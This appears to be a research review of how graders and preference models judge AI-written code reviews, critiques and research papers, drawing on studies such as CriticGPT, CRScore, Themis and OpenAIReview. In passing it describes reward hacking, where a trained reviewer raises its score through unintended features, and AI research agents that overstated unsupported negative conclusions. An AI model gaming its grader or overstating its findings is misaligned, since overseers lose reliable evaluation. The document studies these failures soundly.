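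Disagreement among raters makes a win rate hard to interpret. Suppose each rater picked the better critique 73% of the time, the figure calculated earlier for conference reviewers. A critic that was always better would then win only 73% of comparisons, and CriticGPT's win rate of 62.8% would mean that its critique was better for about 78% of the programs. But McAleese and colleagues warn that writing style also affects people's preferences and may make a model look better than it is. If raters preferred CriticGPT's style, the true figure would be below 78%.

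People's critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than the models' critiques. CriticGPT produced fewer than ChatGPT, and people using CriticGPT produced more than people working alone but fewer than CriticGPT. The raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews even though they contained more false alarms than people's, probably because those reviews also covered more of the real problems. A reward model trained on such preferences will also accept some false alarms.

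Some false alarms are hard to recognise. In one example, CriticGPT reviewed a short program that a person had written to encrypt a message. It objected to the name the program used when loading its encryption library, and to the lack of an authentication tag, which is data that reveals whether someone has altered the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments on this program is invented. A rater who doesn't know the library might credit CriticGPT with finding two security problems.

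OpenAI acknowledges that contractors sometimes make labelling mistakes after a model reports a bug that doesn't exist. It plans to use models like CriticGPT in collecting human comparisons, and one false claim could mislead several raters in the same way.

A preferred critique may also fail to help someone judge the code. McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of solutions to difficult competition problems, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution without running the code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and showing them an AI critique made no significant difference. The critiques came from an early version of CriticGPT without the search step, so the final version might have helped more.

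### Searching with the reward model

OpenAI first used the reward model to train CriticGPT. This version made few false claims but could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search that generates several critiques, scores each with the reward model, and gives a bonus for each problem the critique points out.

Each comment in a critique begins with a quotation from the code. The search forces the critic to begin a quotation and samples four ways of continuing. It keeps the two with the highest reward scores, forces each to begin another quotation, and samples four continuations of each, which makes eight new critiques. It repeats this step until it has completed four rounds. The first round produces 4 critiques and the other three produce 8 each, for a total of 28. The search then chooses the critique with the highest value of:

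reward score + bonus × number of quoted problems

Suppose three of the 28 critiques have the scores in this table. The last three columns show their totals with different bonuses.

| Critique | Reward score | Quoted problems | No bonus | Bonus of 0.2 | Bonus of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| B | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 6 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

The search chooses A with no bonus, B with a bonus of 0.2, and C with a bonus of 0.5. If the reward scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, people would prefer A to B 57% of the time, so the 0.2 bonus makes the search choose a critique that raters would like slightly less. B's two extra comments may point out a bug that A missed, but they may also be nitpicks or made-up problems.

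McAleese and colleagues tried four bonuses, which led CriticGPT to quote an average of two, three, four or five problems. They used the bonus that gave an average of four for most of their results. A larger bonus made critiques more comprehensive but added false claims, and the researchers don't know which balance is best for collecting training data. A company reviewing code for a medical device might accept many false alarms to avoid missing one bug, while a volunteer who maintains a small project might stop reading the reviews. The developer can choose a different bonus for each use without retraining either model.

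At a given level of comprehensiveness, people using CriticGPT wrote critiques with fewer false claims than the search alone could produce, because they often deleted comments that CriticGPT had suggested. They added their own comments less often.

### Evidence about the reward model itself

McAleese and colleagues don't report how often the reward model agrees with contractors on new pairs of critiques, so its accuracy can't be compared with that of the graders of research ideas. The win rates measure the quality of CriticGPT's reviews, which is only indirect evidence that the reward model grades accurately.

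When McAleese and colleagues used the same reward model to search among ChatGPT's critiques, the selected critiques were also more comprehensive. This is some evidence that the reward model could recognise better critiques by a model it hadn't helped to train. ChatGPT's critiques still contained more false claims than CriticGPT's, because a grader can only choose among the critiques it receives.

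There is also some evidence that the scores are useful across different tasks. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor reviewed similarly "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave substantially lower ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison favours CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers where it had reported a problem.

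When the researchers sent people the answers whose critiques had the highest reward scores, people found more real problems and fewer invented ones. This suggests the scores are useful for comparing critiques of different answers as well as critiques of the same answer. The researchers don't give figures for the improvement, so it isn't clear how much work the scores would save.

All of this evidence comes from reviews of short pieces of code. The contractors couldn't explore a whole software project, and the study didn't cover bugs whose causes are spread over many lines.

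### Labels from what programmers did

Rankings by contractors are expensive, but GitHub has millions of real reviews and a record of what happened after them. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *CodeFuse-CR-Bench*, used this record to train a reward model for code reviews in Python projects. They labelled the review of a set of proposed changes positive if someone had marked a review comment as resolved and a programmer had later changed lines that a comment referred to, and negative otherwise. This gave 174,661 positive and 114,458 negative examples.

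Each review has a binary label. The training loss combines the Bradley-Terry loss, on pairs of one positive and one negative review, with a loss that trains the model to label each review correctly on its own. The model resembles a preference model in form, but no person compared two reviews to produce its labels.

Guo and colleagues tested the trained grader as a classifier on a tenth of the data, counting scores above 0.5 as positive. The table compares it with two prompted LLM judges and with a rule that labels every review positive. The figures for that rule are estimates, based on the published results, which imply that about 64% of the test reviews were positive.

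| Grader | Accuracy | "Good" verdicts that were correct | Good reviews recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, with the reviewed file | 75.0% | 79.4% | 81.9% |
| Reward model, without the file | 74.3% | 80.0% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 51.3% | 63.2% | 59.6% |
| Kimi K2, prompted | 43.7% | 59.1% | 42.7% |
| Calling every review good | about 64% | about 64% | 100% |

The reward model therefore leads the simple rule by about 11 percentage points, much less than its 24-point lead over Gemini. It also accepted roughly 37% of the negative reviews.

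Gemini and Kimi did worse than the simple rule, but that doesn't show they were bad at judging reviews. Guo and colleagues asked them to approve or disapprove of a review, then compared their answers with what the programmers had done. A programmer may ignore a correct comment because a deadline is close, or change the line for another reason. The reward model had thousands of examples to learn these habits from, while the LLM judges had none.

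Leaving out the reviewed file lowered accuracy by less than one point, so the reward model evidently relied mostly on the review, its location and the proposed change. It may have learned which kinds of comment programmers tend to act on without checking whether a particular comment is true of the rest of the file. The reported accuracy may also overstate accuracy on new projects, because Guo and colleagues describe splitting the data 90 to 10 but don't mention keeping each project's reviews on the same side of the split.

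Each label applies to a whole set of changes, so a useless comment can get a good label if a useful one appeared beside it. A person comparing the two comments directly could easily tell which was useful. A few thousand such comparisons would show whether the reward model can too.

In the benchmark, half of each AI reviewer's score comes from this reward model and from OpenAI's o3 acting as an LLM judge. The other half comes from rules that check how closely the review matches a human review in wording and location. GPT-5 came first of seven reviewers on the model-based half and sixth on the rule-based half. Guo and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best overall score, 52.4 to Claude Sonnet 4's 47.5. But they define that score as the average of the two halves, and averaging the published halves puts Claude narrowly ahead, 47.0 to 46.6.

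### Checking a review against a list of points

Matching a human review's wording is a poor test, because two good reviews of the same code may discuss different problems. *CRScore* (Naik, Alenius and colleagues, 2025) generates a list of points that a review of a given change might cover, instead of using human reviews. A small language model describes the change and its likely effects, and standard programs that scan code for faults add any problems they find. CRScore then compares the meaning of each sentence in a review with each point, and counts a match if the similarity is above a fixed threshold.

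Suppose a review has four sentences and three match a point on the list. Its conciseness is 3/4, or 0.75. If the list has six points and the review covers two of them, its comprehensiveness is 2/6, or 0.33. The overall relevance score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either number is low:

relevance = 2 × 0.75 × 0.33 / (0.75 + 0.33) = 0.46

CRScore's results provide a baseline for preference models, but they don't show how well such a model would do, because CRScore isn't trained on human preferences. Naik and colleagues had two people rate reviews by nine systems on 300 code changes and compared their relevance ratings with several automatic scores. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

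| Grader | Individual reviews | Ranking of the nine systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| CRScore | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Magicoder, prompted | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| BERTScore (similar meaning to a human review) | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| BLEU (same words as a human review) | 0.00 | −0.30 |

GPT-4o did better than CRScore, which runs on Magicoder, a much smaller and openly available model. Magicoder did much worse than CRScore when used directly as a judge, so CRScore's method of making a list and looking for matches helped.

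CRScore is much better at ranking systems than at scoring individual reviews, because many of its errors cancel out over hundreds of reviews. The nine systems also ranged from a simple program that retrieves old comments to GPT-3.5, so some were easy to tell apart. On individual reviews, CRScore's correlation with human judgement was 0.46, which would mean ordering 73% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. Those pairs mix reviews of different code by systems of very different strength, so choosing the best of eight reviews that one model wrote of the same code change would be harder.

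The two raters agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.88 for relevance, whereas OpenAI's contractors often disagreed about overall quality. The procedure probably explains the difference as much as the raters' skill does. Both raters co-wrote the study, followed detailed guidelines, and used CRScore's list of points after removing false ones and adding missing ones. Naik and colleagues argue that these corrections prevented the list from biasing the raters. But the raters and CRScore were largely checking whether a review covered the same points, which may have raised the correlation between their scores. A more independent test would be to ask programmers which review they would rather receive, without giving them a list.

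The matching step is also unreliable. At the chosen threshold, the raters had also marked only 52% of CRScore's matches, and CRScore found 69% of the raters' matches. CRScore tended to overrate reviews containing code and to underrate short questions such as "Why do we need these imports", which a programmer might find more useful than a paragraph describing the change.

### Similarity to people and usefulness for repairs

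Human review comments taken straight from GitHub are a weak standard. Naik and colleagues' raters gave them an average relevance of 2.1 out of 5, barely above the 2.0 average for the nine automatic systems and well below GPT-3.5's 2.9. A grader that scores reviews by their similarity to these comments will often reward them for resembling a mediocre review.

Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, tested two rewards in CoRAL, a system that trains a language model to write review comments. The first rewards comments that are close in meaning to the human comment on the same code. The second depends on a separate model, which uses the comment to try to repair the code, and is based on how closely that repair matches the programmer's real one.

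The repair reward sensibly aims to favour comments that tell the programmer what to do, since a comment such as "this code is unnecessarily complex" may be true without doing so. But it also favours problems that the repair model can fix. A comment that correctly points out that the whole design is unsafe may get a low reward because the repair model can't act on it.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues then used o3-mini to compare comments from the repair-trained model with comments from the model before reinforcement learning. It preferred the repair-trained model's comments in 70% of comparisons and the earlier model's in 25%, and rated the rest as ties. The researchers also compared 100 pairs of comments themselves and agreed with o3-mini on 76 (Cohen's kappa 0.62). This is the study's only direct comparison with human judgement, and because it tests o3-mini, it doesn't establish that people would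 rank comments in the same order as either reward.

### Preferences from tools and another model

Kapadnis, Naik and Rosé (2025) used preference pairs in *CRScore++*, but an AI model supplied the preferences. They trained small Qwen models to imitate code reviews by GPT-4o mini, which had received warnings from programs that check code for faults. The trained models then wrote 20 reviews for each of 5,000 changes to Python code. GPT-4o mini scored these reviews from 1 to 5 for comprehensiveness, conciseness and relevance, using a list of expected points and the programs' warnings. The researchers paired reviews whose scores differed by at least two points and trained the models to prefer the higher-scoring review in each pair.

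The tools make some of the feedback verifiable. For example, if a checker reports an unused variable, GPT-4o mini can determine whether the review mentions it. But GPT-4o mini must still judge whether the warning is important enough to include. Because the gap between the paired reviews was wide, the models learned mainly from clear-cut choices.

Kapadnis and colleagues also asked people to rate reviews of 33 code changes in each of three programming languages. For the smaller Qwen model, preference training raised people's ratings of comprehensiveness in all three languages and lowered their ratings of conciseness. The results for relevance were less consistent. The table shows average relevance before and after preference training, as rated by GPT-4o mini (from 0 to 1) and by people (from 1 to 5).

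| Language | GPT-4o mini, before | GPT-4o mini, after | People, before | People, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.58 | 0.64 | 3.17 | 3.19 |
| Java | 0.55 | 0.61 | 3.46 | 3.19 |
| JavaScript | 0.53 | 0.60 | 3.44 | 3.51 |

GPT-4o mini's relevance scores rose in every language, while people's relevance ratings barely rose in Python and fell in Java. Kapadnis and colleagues say the human ratings follow the same trends as the automatic ones, which is true for comprehensiveness and conciseness but not for these relevance scores. For the larger Qwen model, people's relevance ratings rose in both languages they tested. With 33 code changes per language, the decline in Java could be due to chance. But GPT-4o mini also supplied the training preferences, so its scores are weak evidence that the reviews got better.

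### Newer graders and whole projects

Studies from 2026 give more evidence about LLM judges than about trained preference models. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) compares two ways of prompting LLM judges on *MCR-Bench*, a set of code-review tasks. When judges scored the general quality of a review comment, their agreement with people was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.55 to 0.60. When they only had to decide whether the comment identified a known defect, kappa rose to between 0.67 and 0.73. Part of the difference may arise because the human standard was whether the comment had found the defect, while the quality scores also covered clarity and usefulness. A quality score could therefore be accurate and still disagree with the human judgement.

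*Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) reports closer agreement on narrower questions. Cohen's kappa between an LLM judge and human annotators was 0.85 for a comment's relevance, 0.76 for its conciseness and 0.64 for its clarity. Weighted kappa was at least 0.97 for all three, because the judge and the annotators rarely differed by more than a small step on the scale. This agreement is good enough for using the judge to remove unclear comments from a dataset, but a comment can be rated highly on all three and still describe a bug that doesn't exist.

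Researchers are also changing the rewards they use to train reviewers. *Sphinx* (2026) proposes scoring reviews against a checklist made from the code change. It argues that training against an LLM judge's general opinion is especially open to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score through features its designers didn't want. Longer reviews tend to satisfy more checklist items, so the reward includes a length penalty. OpenAI instead added a bonus for each extra problem reported, because its trained critic was too cautious. Whether a grader needs a bonus or a penalty depends on which mistakes the reviewer makes after training.

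*Themis* (2026) describes a family of large preference models for code, trained on more than 350,000 preferences between pieces of code in eight programming languages. These models score programs on five criteria, but their accuracy on programs doesn't show whether they can judge reviews. In OpenAI's experiments, a separate classifier learned to detect whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. On the 10% of cases where the largest version of the classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A grader that misjudges the code could therefore give a correct review a low score.

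A limited search of preprints found no public preference model trained on people's choices between reviews of changes to whole software projects. Guo and colleagues' reward model is the closest in subject, but its labels come from programmers' later actions, and its input is the reviewed file, not the whole project. Companies have also studied AI reviewers in everyday use, as in the large online evaluation of Atlassian's RovoDev Code Reviewer cited in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), but such studies don't by themselves test a grader.

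The cost of expert time may be one reason for the gap. OpenAI's contractors needed about 50 minutes to review one short program. A rater comparing two reviews of a change that affects many files would have to understand how those files work together. To measure agreement, a second rater would have to do the same.

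## Whether preferred work is also correct

A grader that matches its raters perfectly can still approve incorrect work, because the raters may share a false belief about the subject, lack the time to check a calculation, or mistake clear writing for careful research. High agreement among raters doesn't rule out any of these problems.

Researchers can check a grader in three ways that don't rely on anyone's preference. They can insert a known error into a piece of work and see whether the grader notices it. They can run the program or carry out the study. Or they can wait to see what happens to the work, such as whether a programmer changes the code after reading a review comment. But inserted errors cover only the mistakes someone thought to insert, rerunning an analysis doesn't show whether it answers the question, and later outcomes depend on more than the quality of the work.

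### How often developers prefer the worse program

Programs are the easiest work to check, because a computer can establish which of two is better on some properties. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, assembled 1,219 pairs of programs that differed in this way and asked developers to choose between them. In the correctness pairs, one program passed a thorough set of tests and the other failed. In the speed pairs, one needed fewer processor instructions. In the security pairs, a tool that scans code for known weaknesses had flagged only one of the two.

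Three developers from a team of 18 judged each pair, and the majority choice counted. Nearly all of the team had more than two years of programming experience, and judgements took about eight minutes on average. The shares in the table are calculated from the published scores, in which an undecided pair counts as half right.

| Property | Chose the better program | Chose the worse program | Undecided |
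|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Speed | 69.6% | 19.8% | 10.6% |
| Security | 22.7% | 3.4% | 73.9% |

The developers were good at spotting incorrect code, but they preferred the slower program in a fifth of the speed pairs. Nobody reported low confidence on any of the three properties, so discarding low-confidence choices would not have removed these mistakes.

The security result would cause a different problem in training. Developers were usually right when they saw a difference in security, but they judged the two programs equally secure in nearly three-quarters of pairs, which would drop out of training as ties. The grader would therefore learn very little about weaknesses that developers don't already notice.

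Liu and colleagues also tested prompted language models from 2024. The best scored lower than the developers on correctness (68.9% against 84.9%) but higher on security (99.5% against 59.7%). Part of this contrast may come from how the researchers made the pairs. People wrote the correct programs and language models wrote the incorrect ones, while GPT-4o wrote the secure versions. A judge that favours machine-written code would therefore lose points on correctness and gain them on security.

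The researchers then trained their own graders, called CodeFavor, which read two programs and a criterion and pick one program. The graders learn from code before and after a programmer's change, and from a weaker model's programs that a stronger model corrected, so they aren't trained on people's choices. One version averaged 77.7% across the three properties, ahead of the developers' 73.2%, but its lead came mainly from security. It was right on only 58.8% of the correctness pairs, so the developers were better judges of whether code works, despite their lower average.

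Explanatory comments in the code made these graders less accurate, although comments don't affect how a program runs. Liu and colleagues trained two of the graders on code without comments. When the team left comments in the test programs, accuracy at judging correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for one grader and from 59.5% to 53.3% for the other. The team suspects that good-looking comments make faulty code seem better. A grader trained on the choices of Nvidia's code raters could have the same weakness.

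Accuracy also depended on the wording of the criterion. When Liu and colleagues left it blank, the first of these graders fell from 95.2% to 82.6% accuracy on security. It could evidently detect many weaknesses but gave them less weight when the prompt didn't mention security. An overall preference score may hide the same kind of gap between the flaws a grader can detect and the weight it gives them.

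### Training on several kinds of code quality

*Themis* provides newer evidence from tests of its own Bradley-Terry graders and dozens of existing graders on about 8,900 pairs of programs. The table gives accuracy in percent for four graders.

| Grader | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, 32 billion parameters | 94 | 85 | 95 | 88 | 95 |
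| Themis, 8 billion parameters | 92 | 84 | 92 | 86 | 93 |
| The same 8-billion model, trained only on correctness | 90 | 59 | 70 | 62 | 76 |
| Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 89 | 61 | 66 | 66 | 73 |

A grader's accuracy on one quality is a poor guide to its accuracy on the others, as the third row shows. A grader trained only on correctness was right 90% of the time on correctness and 59% on speed. Nvidia's much larger reward model had a similar pattern. Training on all five qualities corrected most of this unevenness without lowering accuracy on correctness.

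Some of these labels depend more on people's opinions than others. Most of the speed labels came from measurements of how the programs ran. Most of the readability and security pairs came from GitHub changes that several language models had each classified as attempts to improve readability or security. The newer code counted as better, whether or not the change had worked. The Themis graders had also trained on pairs collected this way, though from other projects and earlier dates, and this gave them an advantage over graders that hadn't.

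A stricter test used programs that language models had written for programming contests. The Themis team collected and ran 40 solutions to each problem, then checked whether each grader ranked the fully correct ones in its top ten. The largest Themis model scored 97% to 99%, depending on the programming language. Athene-RM-70B, an existing reward model, scored only 25% to 29%, although it had been right on 88% of the correctness pairs in the earlier test. A grader that is accurate on pairs someone else has chosen may therefore still fail to find correct work among a model's own attempts.

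Even the largest Themis model's scores correlated only at about 0.5 with the test results across all 40 solutions. Its accuracy fell to 81% to 83% on pairs of programs with changes designed to fool a judge. The smallest Themis model's accuracy on those pairs was 50% to 53%, close to guessing.

CodeFavor and Themis both grade code, which a developer can also check by running it. The nearest equivalent for code reviews and papers is to insert errors and see whether they are caught, as OpenAI did when it used reference bugs to test CriticGPT.

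### Inserting errors into papers

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems that review papers can tell strong papers from weak ones and, separately, whether they can find errors. None of the systems is known to be a preference model. One is a commercial system whose methods are undisclosed, and the others prompt general language models.

For the first test, Nguyen and colleagues took papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences in 2021 and 2022. They compared highly cited papers with rejected ones, prize-winning or highlighted papers with rejected ones, and papers with the highest and lowest review scores. A fourth comparison combined these signals. The systems don't score papers, so the researchers counted each system's comments and treated the paper with fewer comments as the one it ranked higher.

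The best system was OpenAIReview, an open-source program from the Chicago Human+AI Lab, running on GPT-5.5. It divides a paper into passages and checks each one against the neighbouring text and a running summary of the paper. It ordered 83.0% of pairs correctly, with a 95% range of 73% to 91%. It averaged 22 comments on the weaker papers and 16 on the stronger ones.

This figure isn't comparable with the 61% agreement between conference reviewers, because most of the comparisons used papers from opposite ends of the scale. Accuracy was 94% when papers with very high review scores were compared with papers with very low ones. It was 66% when highlighted papers were compared with rejected ones, and the range for that estimate includes chance. Citations and review scores also measure other people's reactions to a paper, so this first test doesn't show whether the comments are correct.

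The second test does so more directly. A program picked out suitable passages in papers from eight fields, including genomics, econometrics and particle physics. One language model rewrote some of these passages to contain an error, and another removed changes that looked like typing mistakes or weren't errors. A system got credit only if it quoted the altered passage and explained the same problem, as judged by a language model. The main results come from 24 papers, three per field.

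OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 found 71.6% of the errors overall. The table compares it with GPT-5.5 given the whole paper and a single prompt.

| Type of inserted error | OpenAIReview | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experiment or analysis | 85.2% | 67.0% |
| False claim | 83.3% | 67.0% |
| Faulty reasoning | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| Small change to the mathematics | 47.3% | 45.8% |

The small mathematical changes include reversed signs and altered subscripts, which a careful reader could often catch by checking a single equation. The best system missed more than half of them, and the running summary barely helped. Six models together found 83.3% of all the errors, including some that GPT-5.5 missed.

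Some systems did much better on one test than on the other. The next table shows how often each system ordered papers correctly and how many inserted errors it found.

| Review system | Language model | Pairs ordered correctly | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAIReview | GPT-5.5 | 83% | 71.6% |
| OpenAIReview | Claude Opus 4.7 | 74% | 68.1% |
| OpenAIReview | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% | 55.8% |
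| Single prompt | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80% | 31.0% |
| Reviewer3 | Not disclosed | 80% | 26.5% |

Reviewer3, the commercial system, was almost as good as the best system at ordering papers, but it found little more than a third as many errors. With DeepSeek's model, the single prompt was better than OpenAIReview at ordering papers but worse at finding errors. The ordering figures are uncertain by about ten points either way, and Reviewer3 can report fewer errors because it gives only a few important comments. Even so, a system can evidently order papers well while missing most of their errors.

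Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of the inserted errors by hand and judged 33 to be genuine, 2 not to be errors and 5 unclear. If those proportions hold for all the inserted errors, the best system's true detection rate could be between about 66% and 87%, depending on how many of the doubtful ones it reported. Errors written by a language model may also be the easiest kind for language models to detect.

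The researchers didn't measure false alarms, so a system that objected to every sentence could find every inserted error even though its reviews would be useless. When the team offered OpenAIReview to the public, with a different model, users voted on 690 comments and disliked 283 of them. A language model classed 109 of the disliked comments as objections to something that wasn't a problem.

### What a preference model would have to show

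The same test won't work on a preference model, which gives a score and doesn't point to errors. A developer could instead make copies of each paper, each with one inserted error, and check whether the model scores the original higher. Guessing would give a pass rate of 50%, so the pass rate isn't directly comparable with the share of errors found. A grader that recognised 71.6% of the errors and guessed on the rest would prefer the original in about 86% of pairs. For the small mathematical changes, the equivalent figure is about 74%.

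This test needs a control because a language model writes the altered passages, and the grader might mark them down for their style. The developer should therefore also have the language model reword correct passages without changing their meaning. If the score falls for 80 of 100 errors and for 75 of 100 harmless rewordings, the grader is responding mostly to the rewording rather than to the errors.

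A grader should also lower a paper's score more for a reversed sign that invalidates the main result than for one in an example that nothing else depends on. Some graders would fail this test automatically. For example, Scientific Judge, which was trained to predict citations, reads only titles and abstracts, so it couldn't distinguish two versions of a paper that differ only in the body.

To test a grader of reviews, the developer could pair a review that identifies an error deliberately inserted in the work with one of similar length and style that describes a plausible but nonexistent problem. This would show whether the grader rewards convincing criticism regardless of whether it is true, as people worry preference-trained graders do. None of the preference models trained on scientists' ratings or conference reviews has a published result on a test like this.

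### Papers with correct numbers and bad conclusions

An inserted error usually affects only one passage, but research can also fail as a whole. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments to produce a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and so knew the questions unusually well, then reviewed the AI-written ones.

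Agents did all the engineering for two papers, including hundreds of experiments. One paper was about whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other was about how to detect that a model for tables of data has become less accurate because its new data differ from the old. People intervened only for things like a software fault, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a "reject" and a "strong reject".

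Both agents reported negative results that their evidence didn't support. In the first project, the reviewer found that the agent seemed to have picked the five main traits by hand and made other choices after seeing the results. In the second, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

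Repeating the experiments wouldn't have exposed these faults, because the conclusions would have been unsupported even if every number had been confirmed. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had invented or hidden results, and the agents supplied code to reproduce every result.

The original authors had also worked on the same question for months, knew which earlier papers already contained similar methods, and recognised the agents' first hypotheses as similar to their own early ideas. They were therefore well placed to see that the agents had stopped too soon. Someone without that background who read only the finished paper might mistake a long list of failed attempts for a thorough search.

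Kirgis and colleagues separately examined the agents' logs and confirmed how short the search was. The first agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The second rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then never changed direction, with 110 hours left before its original deadline. These facts affect how much a negative result is worth, but a grader that scores the final text can't consider them unless the paper includes them.

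AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults. The agents repeatedly had a separate copy of the model review their drafts. It never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out the hand-picked traits and the overstated conclusion. But it listed these among many minor complaints, and its usual verdict, "weak reject", was milder than those of the human reviewers. Another AI tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. A useful grader needs to give the most damaging fault the most weight, which is a separate skill from noticing it.

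Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, but the original authors scored only the first two papers. Because both papers were poor, the study also can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

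A developer could test a preference model by collecting a few dozen AI-written papers on unpublished questions, having the researchers who posed those questions rank the papers, and comparing their rankings with the scores the model gives from the text alone. The papers on which the model and the researchers disagree would show what the model had missed.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

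A research idea has no results to check, so raters have to guess how it would turn out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested such guesses in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea for a study in language processing. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers didn't know which kind they had received. They spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it.

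Other experts had rated the ideas in an earlier study. In this one, 58 reviewers rated the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
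| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas were rated higher than the human ideas on every quality before anyone tried them, but lower on every quality afterwards. With only 43 projects, the difference between the human and AI ideas' final ratings could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' ratings fell significantly more. For most qualities, an idea's rating before the work was only weakly related to its rating afterwards. Among the AI ideas, the relation was negative for excitement.

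The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before the work was done, they often assumed the method would succeed. One wrote that if the experiments went well, the idea would make a solid paper at any conference. Afterwards they could see whether the method had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing costs, which they had rarely mentioned before.

Six of the AI ideas also included human evaluations of the results, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, scores still fell significantly more for the AI ideas. Reviewers judged that the researchers had followed both kinds of idea about equally faithfully, so careless work on the AI ideas probably doesn't explain the larger fall.

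A preference model trained on the earlier ratings would have learned to score the AI system's typical idea higher, while one trained on the later ratings would have learned to score it lower. Both could have matched their own raters well. The graders that Bao and colleagues trained also predict first impressions of untested ideas, although those impressions came from people who knew the subject well.

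The later ratings are better informed but still opinions, and they cover only new ways of prompting language models. The AI system is also old now, and newer ones may propose ideas that hold up better in testing. The experts' difficulty in predicting results is less likely to have changed, because it comes from a lack of evidence.

Si and colleagues suggest training reward models on the results of completed studies, so that the models learn to predict whether an idea will work. Published papers could easily supply many examples, but they over-represent ideas that succeeded. A developer would also need examples of failed projects, which rarely appear in journals.

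### Whether programmers act on a comment

Code reviews produce outcomes much sooner than research does. A programmer reads a comment and either changes the code or doesn't, often within days. Atlassian, a software company, says it judges its AI code reviewer mainly by whether programmers later change the lines its comments refer to.

Atlassian trained a small model, the "comment ranker", on more than 53,000 comments on its own projects to predict whether programmers would change the relevant line of code after a comment. The ranker is a binary classifier trained on individual comments, not a preference model trained on pairs. It scores each new comment from 0 to 1, and the AI reviewer posts only comments above a threshold. Atlassian reports that programmers changed the relevant line after 40% to 45% of the posted comments, compared with about 45% for comments by its engineers.

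The comparison favors the AI reviewer because the ranker had already removed the comments that programmers seemed least likely to act on, while the human comments were unfiltered. Programmers left the line unchanged after more than half of their colleagues' comments, but it is unlikely that all of those comments were wrong. Some were probably questions or suggestions for later.

The ranker reads only the comment, not the code. Suppose an AI reviewer writes "this value may be missing, so check it before use" about two programs. In one the value can be missing, and in the other an earlier line rules that out. The ranker must give both comments the same score, although only one is right.

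The ranker's accuracy also depended on where Atlassian used it. Atlassian trained the first version on about 10,000 comments from a limited number of projects. When it extended the ranker to all its projects, the share of comments followed by a code change fell from about 40% to 33%, and recovered only after Atlassian retrained the ranker on the larger set. The share stayed steady, however, when Atlassian switched the model that wrote the comments from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ranker had apparently learned something about what programmers respond to that didn't depend on one model's style.

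A review comment can lead to a code change and still be trivial or wrong. Renaming a variable takes a few seconds, so a programmer may do it just to close the discussion, whereas a correct warning about the whole design could take weeks to address. A grader trained on whether comments led to changes will tend to favour small, easy requests. A programmer who trusts the reviewer may also follow a wrong comment and add an unnecessary check or even introduce a bug, and Atlassian's measure would count either change as a success.

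People sometimes mark a comment as resolved even though they dislike it. Users of the public version of OpenAIReview marked 41% of the comments they disliked as resolved, compared with 24% of those they liked. Nguyen and colleagues think that people also used the button to dismiss comments they disagreed with. A grader trained to treat every resolved comment as good would have learned from many that users disliked. Guo and colleagues reduced this problem in their code-review grader by also requiring a later change to the code.

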